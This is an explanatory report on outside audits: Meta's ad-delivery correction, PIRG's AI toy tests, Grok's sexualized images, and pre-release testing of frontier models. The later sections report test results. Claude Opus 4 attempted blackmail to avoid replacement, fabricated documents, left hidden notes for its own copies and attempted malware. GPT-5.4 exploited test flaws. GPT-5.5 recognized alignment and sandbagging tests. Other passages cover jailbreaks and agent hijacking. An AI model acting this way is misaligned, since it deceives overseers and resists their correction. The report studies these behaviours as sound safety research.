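The main change was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta put into use for housing ads in January 2023. It compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did, then adjusts Meta's bids to bring the two groups closer together:

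1. **Find the eligible audience.** This is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta estimates its make-up from a sample of about 6,000 users and gives more weight to people who see more ads.
2. **Measure the actual audience.** Meta counts how many of the ad's impressions, or showings, went to each group. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code, then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.
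3. **Calculate the variance.** Meta takes the difference between each group's share of the eligible and actual audiences, ignores the minus signs, adds the differences and halves the total.
4. **Adjust the bids.** A machine learning model predicts whether raising or lowering the bid for a particular user would reduce the variance. It gets a numerical summary of the user but isn't told that person's race or sex.
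5. **Repeat.** Meta measures the audience again as the ad runs and makes further adjustments.

Suppose the eligible audience for an apartment ad is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, while the actual audience is 32%, 22%, 38% and 8%. The differences are 12, 2, 12 and 2 points, which add up to 28. The variance is half that sum, or 14%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 14 of every 100 impressions from one group to another.

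A small change in a bid can decide who sees an ad. Meta ranks competing ads by multiplying each bid by the predicted chance that the user will act, then adding a score for the ad's quality. Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05. Its total is 0.25, so it loses to an ad with a total of 0.28. If the VRS raises the bid to 12, the apartment ad's total becomes 0.29 and it wins.

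The VRS corrects only the skew that arises in delivery. If an advertiser chooses a neighborhood where 90% of users are white, the system will aim for an audience that is about 90% white.

### Targets and verification

The settlement measured success by coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stayed below 5% or 10%. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages during the year. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid and the department approved, checked the results every four months. The following figures are for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the vast majority of housing ads:

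| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. But about one in seven of the larger ads still had a racial variance above 10%.

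For *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every housing ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse had no individual-level data from the real ads, so it created artificial data to test how Meta drew its samples and estimated race. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone a race, and that Meta's calculations left out some impressions. It judged that neither problem affected compliance.

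An exact match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no information about cost. The settlement let it request anything it needed to verify the targets, and a court could resolve disputes over access. Guidehouse was not asked to assess whether the VRS helped more people see housing ads.

### What independent tests found

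Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the first independent test of the VRS on real ads. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as housing, which turns the system on. The ads were actually for hair products, golf, education, insurance and financial services, because leaving the label off a real housing ad could have led Meta to reject it and the researchers' future ads. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20.

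Without the housing label, racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With the label, it fell below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the label, so there was less to correct.

The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact figures, because the researchers couldn't see the make-up of Meta's eligible audience. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that used the VRS. This method assumes that the VRS works, and it favors those ads in the comparison. The hair product ad gives simpler evidence, since its audience was 60% to 65% Black without the label and 43% to 44% Black with it.

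With the correction, labeled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, the system reduced the gap between the two groups while showing the ad less often to both.

This seems avoidable. When the researchers split the same $20 equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they generally reached more people in every group than a single campaign using the VRS did. Most advertisers don't have the data to do this, but Meta could do it for them.

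Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's targets. The targets are based on impressions instead of people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced if half the eligible audience was male. They also give every ad equal weight, regardless of how many impressions it gets. Using Meta's data on political ads as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out ads that accounted for 79% of all impressions. They had no evidence that Meta did this, and suggested Guidehouse check.

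### Changes with and without a court order

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, so its voluntary use of the system can be compared with its court-supervised use for housing ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, much closer to the result with no label than to the result with a housing label. Variance stayed above 10%, but Meta had published no targets for job and credit ads that anyone could hold it to. The comparison used one ad and three audiences, so it is suggestive at best.

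The history of the targeting tools also suggests that legal action had more effect than publication. After publication alone, Facebook announced new rules, apologized when they failed and suspended one feature. It limited targeting more broadly after HUD's complaint and the civil rights groups' lawsuits. Facebook was also under pressure from the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, which broke in March 2018, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause of the broader limits.

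The evidence that legal pressure led Meta to change its system is stronger for ad delivery. Ali and colleagues published their findings in April 2019, but Meta introduced the VRS nearly four years later, under a settlement that required it. The audits still contributed, because ProPublica's first article led HUD to start looking at Facebook.

### The end of the settlement

Meta's duty to run the VRS and report on it ended with the settlement's term on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether the system is still in use. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' policies, recorded that Meta's help page still gave housing ads a special category the day before the term ended, but this doesn't show whether the category or the VRS remained afterward.

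Public reporting had stopped long before the term ended. A report every four months would have made ten by then, but the Justice Department's page on the case lists five, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Guidehouse may have kept reporting privately to the department and Meta. The department promised not to sue Meta over these allegations during the term, so it is now free to sue over later conduct. Such a lawsuit looks unlikely under the current administration, because an April 2025 executive order required agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent.

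Outsiders could check whether the system still works by repeating the paired test. At $20 an ad, all 72 ads would cost about $1,440.

### The legal risk to auditors

Auditors who buy ads under their own names and follow the platform's rules run a fairly small legal risk. The risk grows when they use fake accounts or collect data automatically, which Facebook's terms of service forbid. The company can close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract. For years researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing a computer without authorization, because prosecutors could argue that breaking a website's terms made access unauthorized.

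Alan Mislove, one of Ali's co-authors, was among the academics who challenged that reading in *Sandvig v. Barr*. They wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. In March 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a public website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Act, then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a threat of prosecution. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly but left open whether written terms can ever make access unauthorized. Neither decision stops a platform from suing or banning a researcher.

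Facebook used that power against researchers at New York University. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy had asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers end the project, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its ad library. It cited users' privacy and its obligations under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Sam Levine, then a senior official at the commission, replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

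The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, including discrimination. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to request non-public data through a national regulator, which in Meta's case is usually Ireland's. The platform can ask for changes if a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The law also covers access to public data, and in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made this access too burdensome. A study confined to housing ads in North Carolina would not qualify under the law, so American auditors still have to buy ads and infer who saw them.

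## An AI toy and an image generator restricted after outside tests

In November 2025 a consumer group reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear, discussed sex in detail and told users where to find knives. Its maker, FoloToy of Singapore, stopped selling it almost at once, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to the model the toy used. Kumma was back on sale ten days later and did well in the same group's tests the next year. In January 2026 the chatbot Grok was turning photographs of real people into sexualized images. The companies behind it restricted the feature in stages as governments threatened them, but the restrictions had gaps. A few examples were enough to show both faults, whereas researchers had needed carefully matched experiments to show that Facebook skewed its ads.

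### How the toy testers worked

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, part of the Public Interest Research Group, surveys the toy market every year. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots. One could not stay connected to the internet. The others were a small robot called Miko 3, a stuffed rocket named Grok (unrelated to the chatbot of the same name), and Kumma, which cost $99.

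The testers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

All three toys mostly deflected mature subjects in brief exchanges. In long ones, Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, became sexually explicit and brought up subjects the testers had not mentioned. It also answered direct questions about where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

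Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way their testers did. The answers about knives are harder to dismiss because a plain question was enough to get them. The two rival toys refused most such questions, so the fault was avoidable. Miko 3's good result in long conversations means less because the toy forgot nearly everything between prompts.

### Ten days off sale

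PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma. On 14 November OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy paused sales of all its products, as Futurism reported. On 24 November FoloToy announced that it was gradually restoring sales.

FoloToy says it paused sales after learning of the report's findings, then reviewed its systems, strengthened its content moderation and sent new safety rules to the toys through its cloud service. This nearly meets the Belfer Center's measure of a documented response, but FoloToy describes the changes too vaguely to check without testing a bear. The company also doesn't mention OpenAI's suspension, which may have mattered as much as the report.

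PIRG tested the bear again. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that by December 2025 Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices. In PIRG's tests of seven toys for its November 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

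In PIRG's 2025 tests, a plastic bunny that Alilo markets for children as young as three also gave explicit answers. Alilo said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny failed again in a 2026 retest. Alilo's promise was similar to the first company's, and only the retest showed that the outcomes differed.

A passed retest is weaker evidence than a failed one, because these toys can answer the same question differently each time. If testers held 30 long conversations and saw no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Two good results a year apart make it likely that FoloToy improved the bear, but they can't show that it never fails.

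### What suppliers and retailers can cut off

FoloToy rented the model that produced Kumma's replies from OpenAI, so OpenAI could act without a court or a regulator. It did so only after PIRG published its findings. PIRG had earlier asked why OpenAI let other companies put its models in children's toys when OpenAI itself barred children under 13 from using them. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to keep minors safe.

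A supplier has less power over a customer that can switch to another supplier. Kumma's owners could already choose among several models, and the bear gave its most detailed account of lighting a match while running one from Mistral, a French company. After sales resumed, reports differed on which model powered the bear. Futurism found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the options, while Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* found GPT-4o named on FoloToy's website. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the site named a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance, a Chinese company. The first two accounts suggest that OpenAI restored FoloToy's access, in which case the cutoff lasted less than two weeks.

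Suppliers also do little to screen developers in advance. In March 2026 PIRG applied for developer access to five companies' models. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the intended product, and that only Anthropic asked whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

Retailers can restrict a whole category of products. On 23 November 2026, days after PIRG's second round of tests, more than 150 organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. Amazon first replied that its sellers must obey the law. Giella (2026) reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that by 2 December Amazon was removing most of these toys, and that it said brands must now get approval and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Tangermann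 (2026) reported in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that eBay had not done the same.

The timing suggests that the tests and the letter prompted Amazon to act, but a California law is another possible reason. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* notes that the law will soon ban sales of such toys for four years. Amazon removed not only the toys with the worst conversations but also Miko's and Curio's products, which had resisted most of the testers' questions in 2025. A retailer also can't stop manufacturers from selling directly, and in 2025 FoloToy was selling Kumma from its own website.

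### Counting Grok's images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users gained a tool for editing images with Grok, and many used it to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. Most of the pictures showed women, and some appeared to show children. Because Grok posted the results publicly, the problem was visible without an audit, and outside groups tried to measure its scale.

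The New York Times (2026) used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images that Grok had posted between 1 and 7 January, one to find images containing women and the other to classify whether those images were sexual. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the number of sexualized images in the sample at 12,995, or 65%. CCDH judged that 101 of these showed children. Scaled up to all the posted images, these counts give estimates of about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children.

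The sample is so large that chance adds little uncertainty to the larger estimate, which has a 95% range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The range for children is much wider in proportion, about 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate is based on only 101 images.

Misclassification could matter more, because CCDH used AI to help sort the images. If the software had mistaken 50 adults for children, half the estimate for children would be wrong, while 50 mistakes in the other direction would hardly change the 65% figure. Checking flagged images by hand therefore matters most for the rarest category.

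Both totals count images, not victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Press accounts of "millions" of nonconsensual images therefore go further than CCDH's data. Both counts also covered only public posts, so they missed anything users made privately. The totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only images of women and covered a shorter period. Its estimate works out to about 200,000 images a day, compared with about 270,000 for CCDH.

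Sampling existing posts also meant that the researchers did not have to generate anything themselves, which would have been a crime for images of children.

### Restrictions and threats in January 2026

Both estimates came out on 22 January, eight days after the main restriction, so they can't have caused it. Governments had been acting on the examples already in public view:

| January 2026 | Government action | Restriction on Grok |
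|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself | X limits the image tool to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | – |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; the European Commission's president warns that the EU will act if the companies do not | – |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X bars edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and blocks the feature where it is illegal |

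X limited Grok's image generation to subscribers after Ofcom first contacted the company but before any country had blocked Grok. Fewer people could then make deepfake nudes, but Grok still produced them for subscribers. The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* quotes the British prime minister's office complaining that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service".

Indonesian and Malaysian officials evidently thought the limit was inadequate. They said existing controls could not prevent fake pornographic content, especially of women and minors, according to an Associated Press report reposted by a blogger, plawiuk (2026).

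X announced the wider ban on 14 January, hours after California opened its investigation, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*. California's investigation probably did not prompt the ban. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the European Commission had taken note of "additional measures" before X's statement, which suggests that X was already preparing them. Given the dates, the two national blocks and Ofcom's investigation are more plausible causes. Public anger was growing over the same days, so we can't tell from the timing how much any one government contributed.

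### Whether the restrictions worked

Despite the restrictions, the standalone Grok app could reportedly still produce such images of real people after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Ofcom said in February that Britain's Online Safety Act limited its power over images made by standalone chatbots, and that its investigation did not include xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026).

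In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. This finding shows a failure to remove images, but it doesn't establish that people could still make new ones.

Repeating CCDH's sampling would be a better test. If the sexualized share of Grok's public images had fallen from 65% to 10%, a random sample of 400 would clearly show the drop. But even at January's rate, that sample would contain only about two images of children, too few to measure a change. Ofcom also announced an audit, which, according to Digital Policy Alert, was due to test how X and Grok behaved in February and March 2026.

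Ofcom's case has moved slowly. Figueiredo (2026), in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*, reported that Ofcom could ask a court to block X, but only on strong evidence. By August 2026, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* had raised concerns about the safeguards meant to keep children from seeing pornography on X, but Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. X had restricted Grok within days of Ofcom's first contact, so the prospect of enforcement worked faster than the formal process. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks were also quick, but Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) describes them as temporary.

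The argument over who is responsible has moved to the courts. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make sexual images of children. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the company's first such case against a user. On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that they removed standard safeguards to attract users. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the companies' AI business, by then part of SpaceX, blames "bad actors" and says it tightened protections promptly.

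If CCDH's estimate is right and 65% of the images Grok posted were sexualized, making such images was a main use of the tool, not a rare abuse. The estimate doesn't show how many people were responsible, since one user can request thousands of images.

### Why FoloToy moved faster

FoloToy lost about ten days of sales before Christmas, which was costly for a small toymaker, but it could change the bear's behaviour from its own servers without a recall. Restricting Grok's image tool meant giving up a feature that was drawing people to X. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk at first laughed at the altered images and praised a spike in user growth while they were spreading. The first restriction kept the tool available to paying users.

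Musk also controlled both the model and the social network, so neither depended on an outside supplier the way FoloToy depended on OpenAI. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores, so their position is closer to Amazon's, but people could also use Grok through a web browser. The national blocks cut off access, as a supplier might have done, but only within each country.

Delay also did far more harm in Grok's case. At the average rate CCDH reported, each extra day meant another 270,000 sexualized images. The examples that justified restricting the tool were public from the start, and waiting for a reliable total would have delayed the restriction by more than a week.

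## Outside testing of frontier models before release

Outsiders tested Kumma and Grok after release. Developers of frontier models also let some outsiders test a model before release, when a fix can still reach every user. These tests are mostly voluntary, and the developer decides what to do about the results. The public usually learns of the tests from the system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

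Outside testing has so far most clearly affected safeguards. OpenAI repaired flaws that Britain's AI Security Institute found around the time of two launches in 2025. There is much less evidence that outside testing has led a developer to hold a model back. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic says its own staff had already seen most of the same problems. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it cited its own tests.

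### How a pre-release test runs

Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator agree on which risks to test, what access the evaluator gets and how each will protect its secrets. Developers hire private evaluators such as Apollo under contract, while government institutes work under voluntary agreements. AISI gives each company and each test a code name, and it wants developers to promise not to log its questions, because a developer who saw them could train a model to pass the test.

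AISI does much of the work before it receives the model. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes designing the experiments, setting the scoring rules and drafting the form of the report in advance. This leaves time for quality checks that a launch deadline would otherwise prevent. It also makes it harder for the testers to change the experiments or scoring rules after seeing the results.

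The developer then gives evaluators access to a snapshot, a copy of the model saved at some point in training. Evaluators usually want two versions: the one intended for release and a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The second shows what the model can do if someone defeats its safeguards. AISI also asks for the developer's own results and regular talks with the developer's technical staff.

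AISI planned its tests in three tiers, with a worrying result in one leading to the next:

| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored efforts to draw out abilities, new attacks, some probing by experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive expert testing, sometimes with trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't | Several weeks |

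A developer who offers one week has therefore ruled out the deepest tier, whatever the lighter tests find.

The results of outside tests go to the developer, whose executives decide how to respond. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, describes how one internal team summarized the evidence, another criticized the summary, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy then chose the level of safeguards.

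Developers vary in how much they publish of what outside testers find. Anthropic reproduced Apollo's summary at length, including the advice against deployment. The same system card lists the areas covered in joint tests by AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) but gives no results. A year later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave detailed scores from AISI and a short summary of CAISI's findings.

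OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports. A test might show that a model can do something, that a safeguard withstands attack, or that one model outperforms another. Evaluators should also describe the computing budget and the harness, meaning the tools, prompts and memory around the model, since both can change a score. Reports written this way would be easier to interpret, but the guidance sets no minimum testing time and doesn't address whether evaluators may publish findings the developer dislikes.

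### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo tests models for deception and sabotage. In most of its scenarios for Claude Opus 4, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", then put it in a situation where deceiving people would help. Apollo found more strategic deception in an early snapshot of the model than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs the model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading malware.

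Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, publicly or internally.

Anthropic published that advice in May 2025, when it released the finished model. It said Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what its own staff had already observed. It attributed most of the behaviour to early versions' broader tendency to obey almost any harmful system prompt (the standing instructions a business writes when it builds a product on the model). While investigating, staff found they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to the training, after which the model very rarely followed such instructions.

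Apollo documented the fault in an earlier version of the model, but Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the version it released. Only Anthropic assessed the repair, and it concluded from its own simulated scenarios that the final model would behave roughly like other models already in use.

The released model still showed some related behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, it learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only accept replacement or attempt blackmail. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic argued that such behaviour was hard to provoke outside extreme scenarios and did not amount to a major new risk.

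Apollo can hardly be credited with the repair if Anthropic already knew of the fault. Anthropic is the source of that claim, but its admission that it lost a dataset makes its account more believable. Apollo's result may still have made the repair more urgent, and its blunt advice gave readers a judgment from outside Anthropic. Whether Anthropic followed the advice depends on how much the model changed between the snapshot and the release, which could have been measured by repeating Apollo's tests.

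Other outside testers may have had more influence on the terms of the release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It considered evidence from outside experts who had tried to get dangerous help from the model, several of whom reported that it performed differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic's own trials also supported the decision, so it is uncertain how much the experts influenced it.

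### Flaws that OpenAI repaired after government tests

AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 is better evidence that outside testing changes a product. The institute started testing in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that defeat safeguards across many harmful requests, in this case requests about biological weapons.

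OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed product settings, corrected its policy enforcement and retrained some of the classifiers that screen for harmful content. Some of these fixes closed gaps that could let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.

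AISI had access that no real attacker would have. OpenAI let it switch off individual defences, test without being banned, and read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Some of the flaws it found would have been much harder for an ordinary user to discover. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, and an attacker developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered many warnings.

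| Tester and product | What the tester found | OpenAI's response | Was it before launch? | Who checked the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Universal jailbreaks and gaps in moderation | Changed settings, enforcement and classifiers | The work spanned both launches, and OpenAI doesn't date each repair | AISI, through repeated attacks |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session | Fixed them within one business day | No, CAISI found them in the released product | OpenAI reported the repair itself |
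| AISI, GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests | Updated the safeguards several times | Apparently, since the updates preceded the final configuration | AISI tried but could not |

CAISI's finding drew the fastest response. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the two flaws after release. Its staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The attack had to work against the whole product, so testing the model alone before launch might have missed it.

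The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the weakness and tests again. The procedure is sound, but this general statement doesn't show which outside report changed which safeguard.

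Anthropic has arranged similar access. CyberScoop reports that British and American government researchers tested Claude at several stages of development and found a universal jailbreak and several attacks that used hidden instructions to bypass its protections.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. It offered the model to selected organizations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's systems.

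Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. In the company's own tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic also says its formal safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

Outside groups, including METR, the research group Epoch AI and government organizations, tested the model before the announcement. Anthropic says it used their results in its overall risk assessment, which was made under its formal safety policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The testers' documented role was therefore in a process that did not require the decision, and Anthropic's explanation does not credit them with that decision.

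The outside results were also less alarming than Anthropic's own. In tests that Anthropic's system card describes without naming the tester, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. But the simulated networks had common weaknesses and no active defenders, and the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing. Anthropic would probably have withheld the model even without these tests. They were mainly useful because they gave the public some independent evidence for a claim that also made Anthropic's product look impressive.

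In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute published its own scores, which can be set beside those it gave GPT-5.5:

| AISI's test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cybersecurity tasks | 73% solved | 67% solved (± 16 points) |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network | 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Simulated attack on an industrial control system | Not solved | Not solved |
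| Developer's decision | Selected partners only | General launch, with some cybersecurity uses reserved for approved users |

With ten attempts each, chance could easily produce the difference between three successes and one. Two companies thus received similar results from the same institute and made different release decisions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics used the same comparison to accuse Anthropic of exaggeration. OpenAI may instead have trusted its safeguards more than Anthropic trusted the ones it had in April. An ability score can't settle that disagreement, because the risk of a release also depends on who gets the model and what the safeguards block.

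Anthropic did not keep the restriction for later models. Epoch AI dates the release of Claude Mythos 5 to June, and in its risk assessment for that model, Anthropic takes into account that it had made Claude Fable 5 generally available.

### What a short window hides

A model may fail every attempt in a short test because the testers chose poor tools or stopped too soon. The GPT-5.5 result shows how much the outcome depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. If testers had time for only five attempts, they would see no success about 59% of the time and might report that the model could not do the task.

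In one test, outside evaluators asked Mythos Preview to rediscover five insights from an unpublished piece of machine learning research, work that would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. It found four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that a time limit helped prevent it from finding the fifth, and describes the results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

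Computing budgets also limit what testers can find. According to OpenAI, models performed up to 59% better on AISI's simulated attacks when AISI gave them ten times as much text to work with, and scores were still rising at the largest budget. A determined attacker might use more computing power than the testers did.

Rushed testing can also make a model look more capable than it is, because testers need time to check how it reached its answers. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and no longer counting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

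Charnock and colleagues accept that longer windows can delay a release and take up the developer's staff time. They add that the model may change so much during 20 business days that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the one on sale.

### Testing a model that is still changing

An evaluator with only one testing window has to choose between testing early and testing late. Early testing gives the developer time to fix problems, but the developer may then change the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and the results may soon be out of date. Late testing examines a model close to the final product but leaves the company little time to act, so a serious finding would mean postponing the launch.

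Reassuring test results also go out of date. In May 2026, about a month after the first results, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten. No model had completed the industrial attack before, including the version of Mythos Preview tested in April.

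AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one, but it considers it an open question how close the resemblance must be. Repeated rounds of testing, as in AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI, avoid part of the problem because testers can try to break each fix, but they require a developer willing to keep the testers involved for months. Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4 would have been far more informative if Anthropic had paid for a second round.

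### Models that notice they are in a test

A model may behave better during a test than in use. Testers look for this by reading its reasoning, the working text many models produce before answering. In 22.1% of samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 recognized an alignment test, which checks for unwanted behaviour. The rates for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%.

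One of Apollo's tests checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The test includes information that a high score could lead the developer to remove an ability or block the model's release, which creates an incentive to score below 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6%, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning included statements that this might be an alignment test, and some samples identified the type of test. No such statements appeared when Apollo removed the incentive to score badly.

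Apollo's result shows how GPT-5.5 behaves when it often suspects a test, and is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it does not. GPT-5.5 could also be recognising tests more than 52% of the time, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4's reasoning often left out information that had influenced its behaviour.

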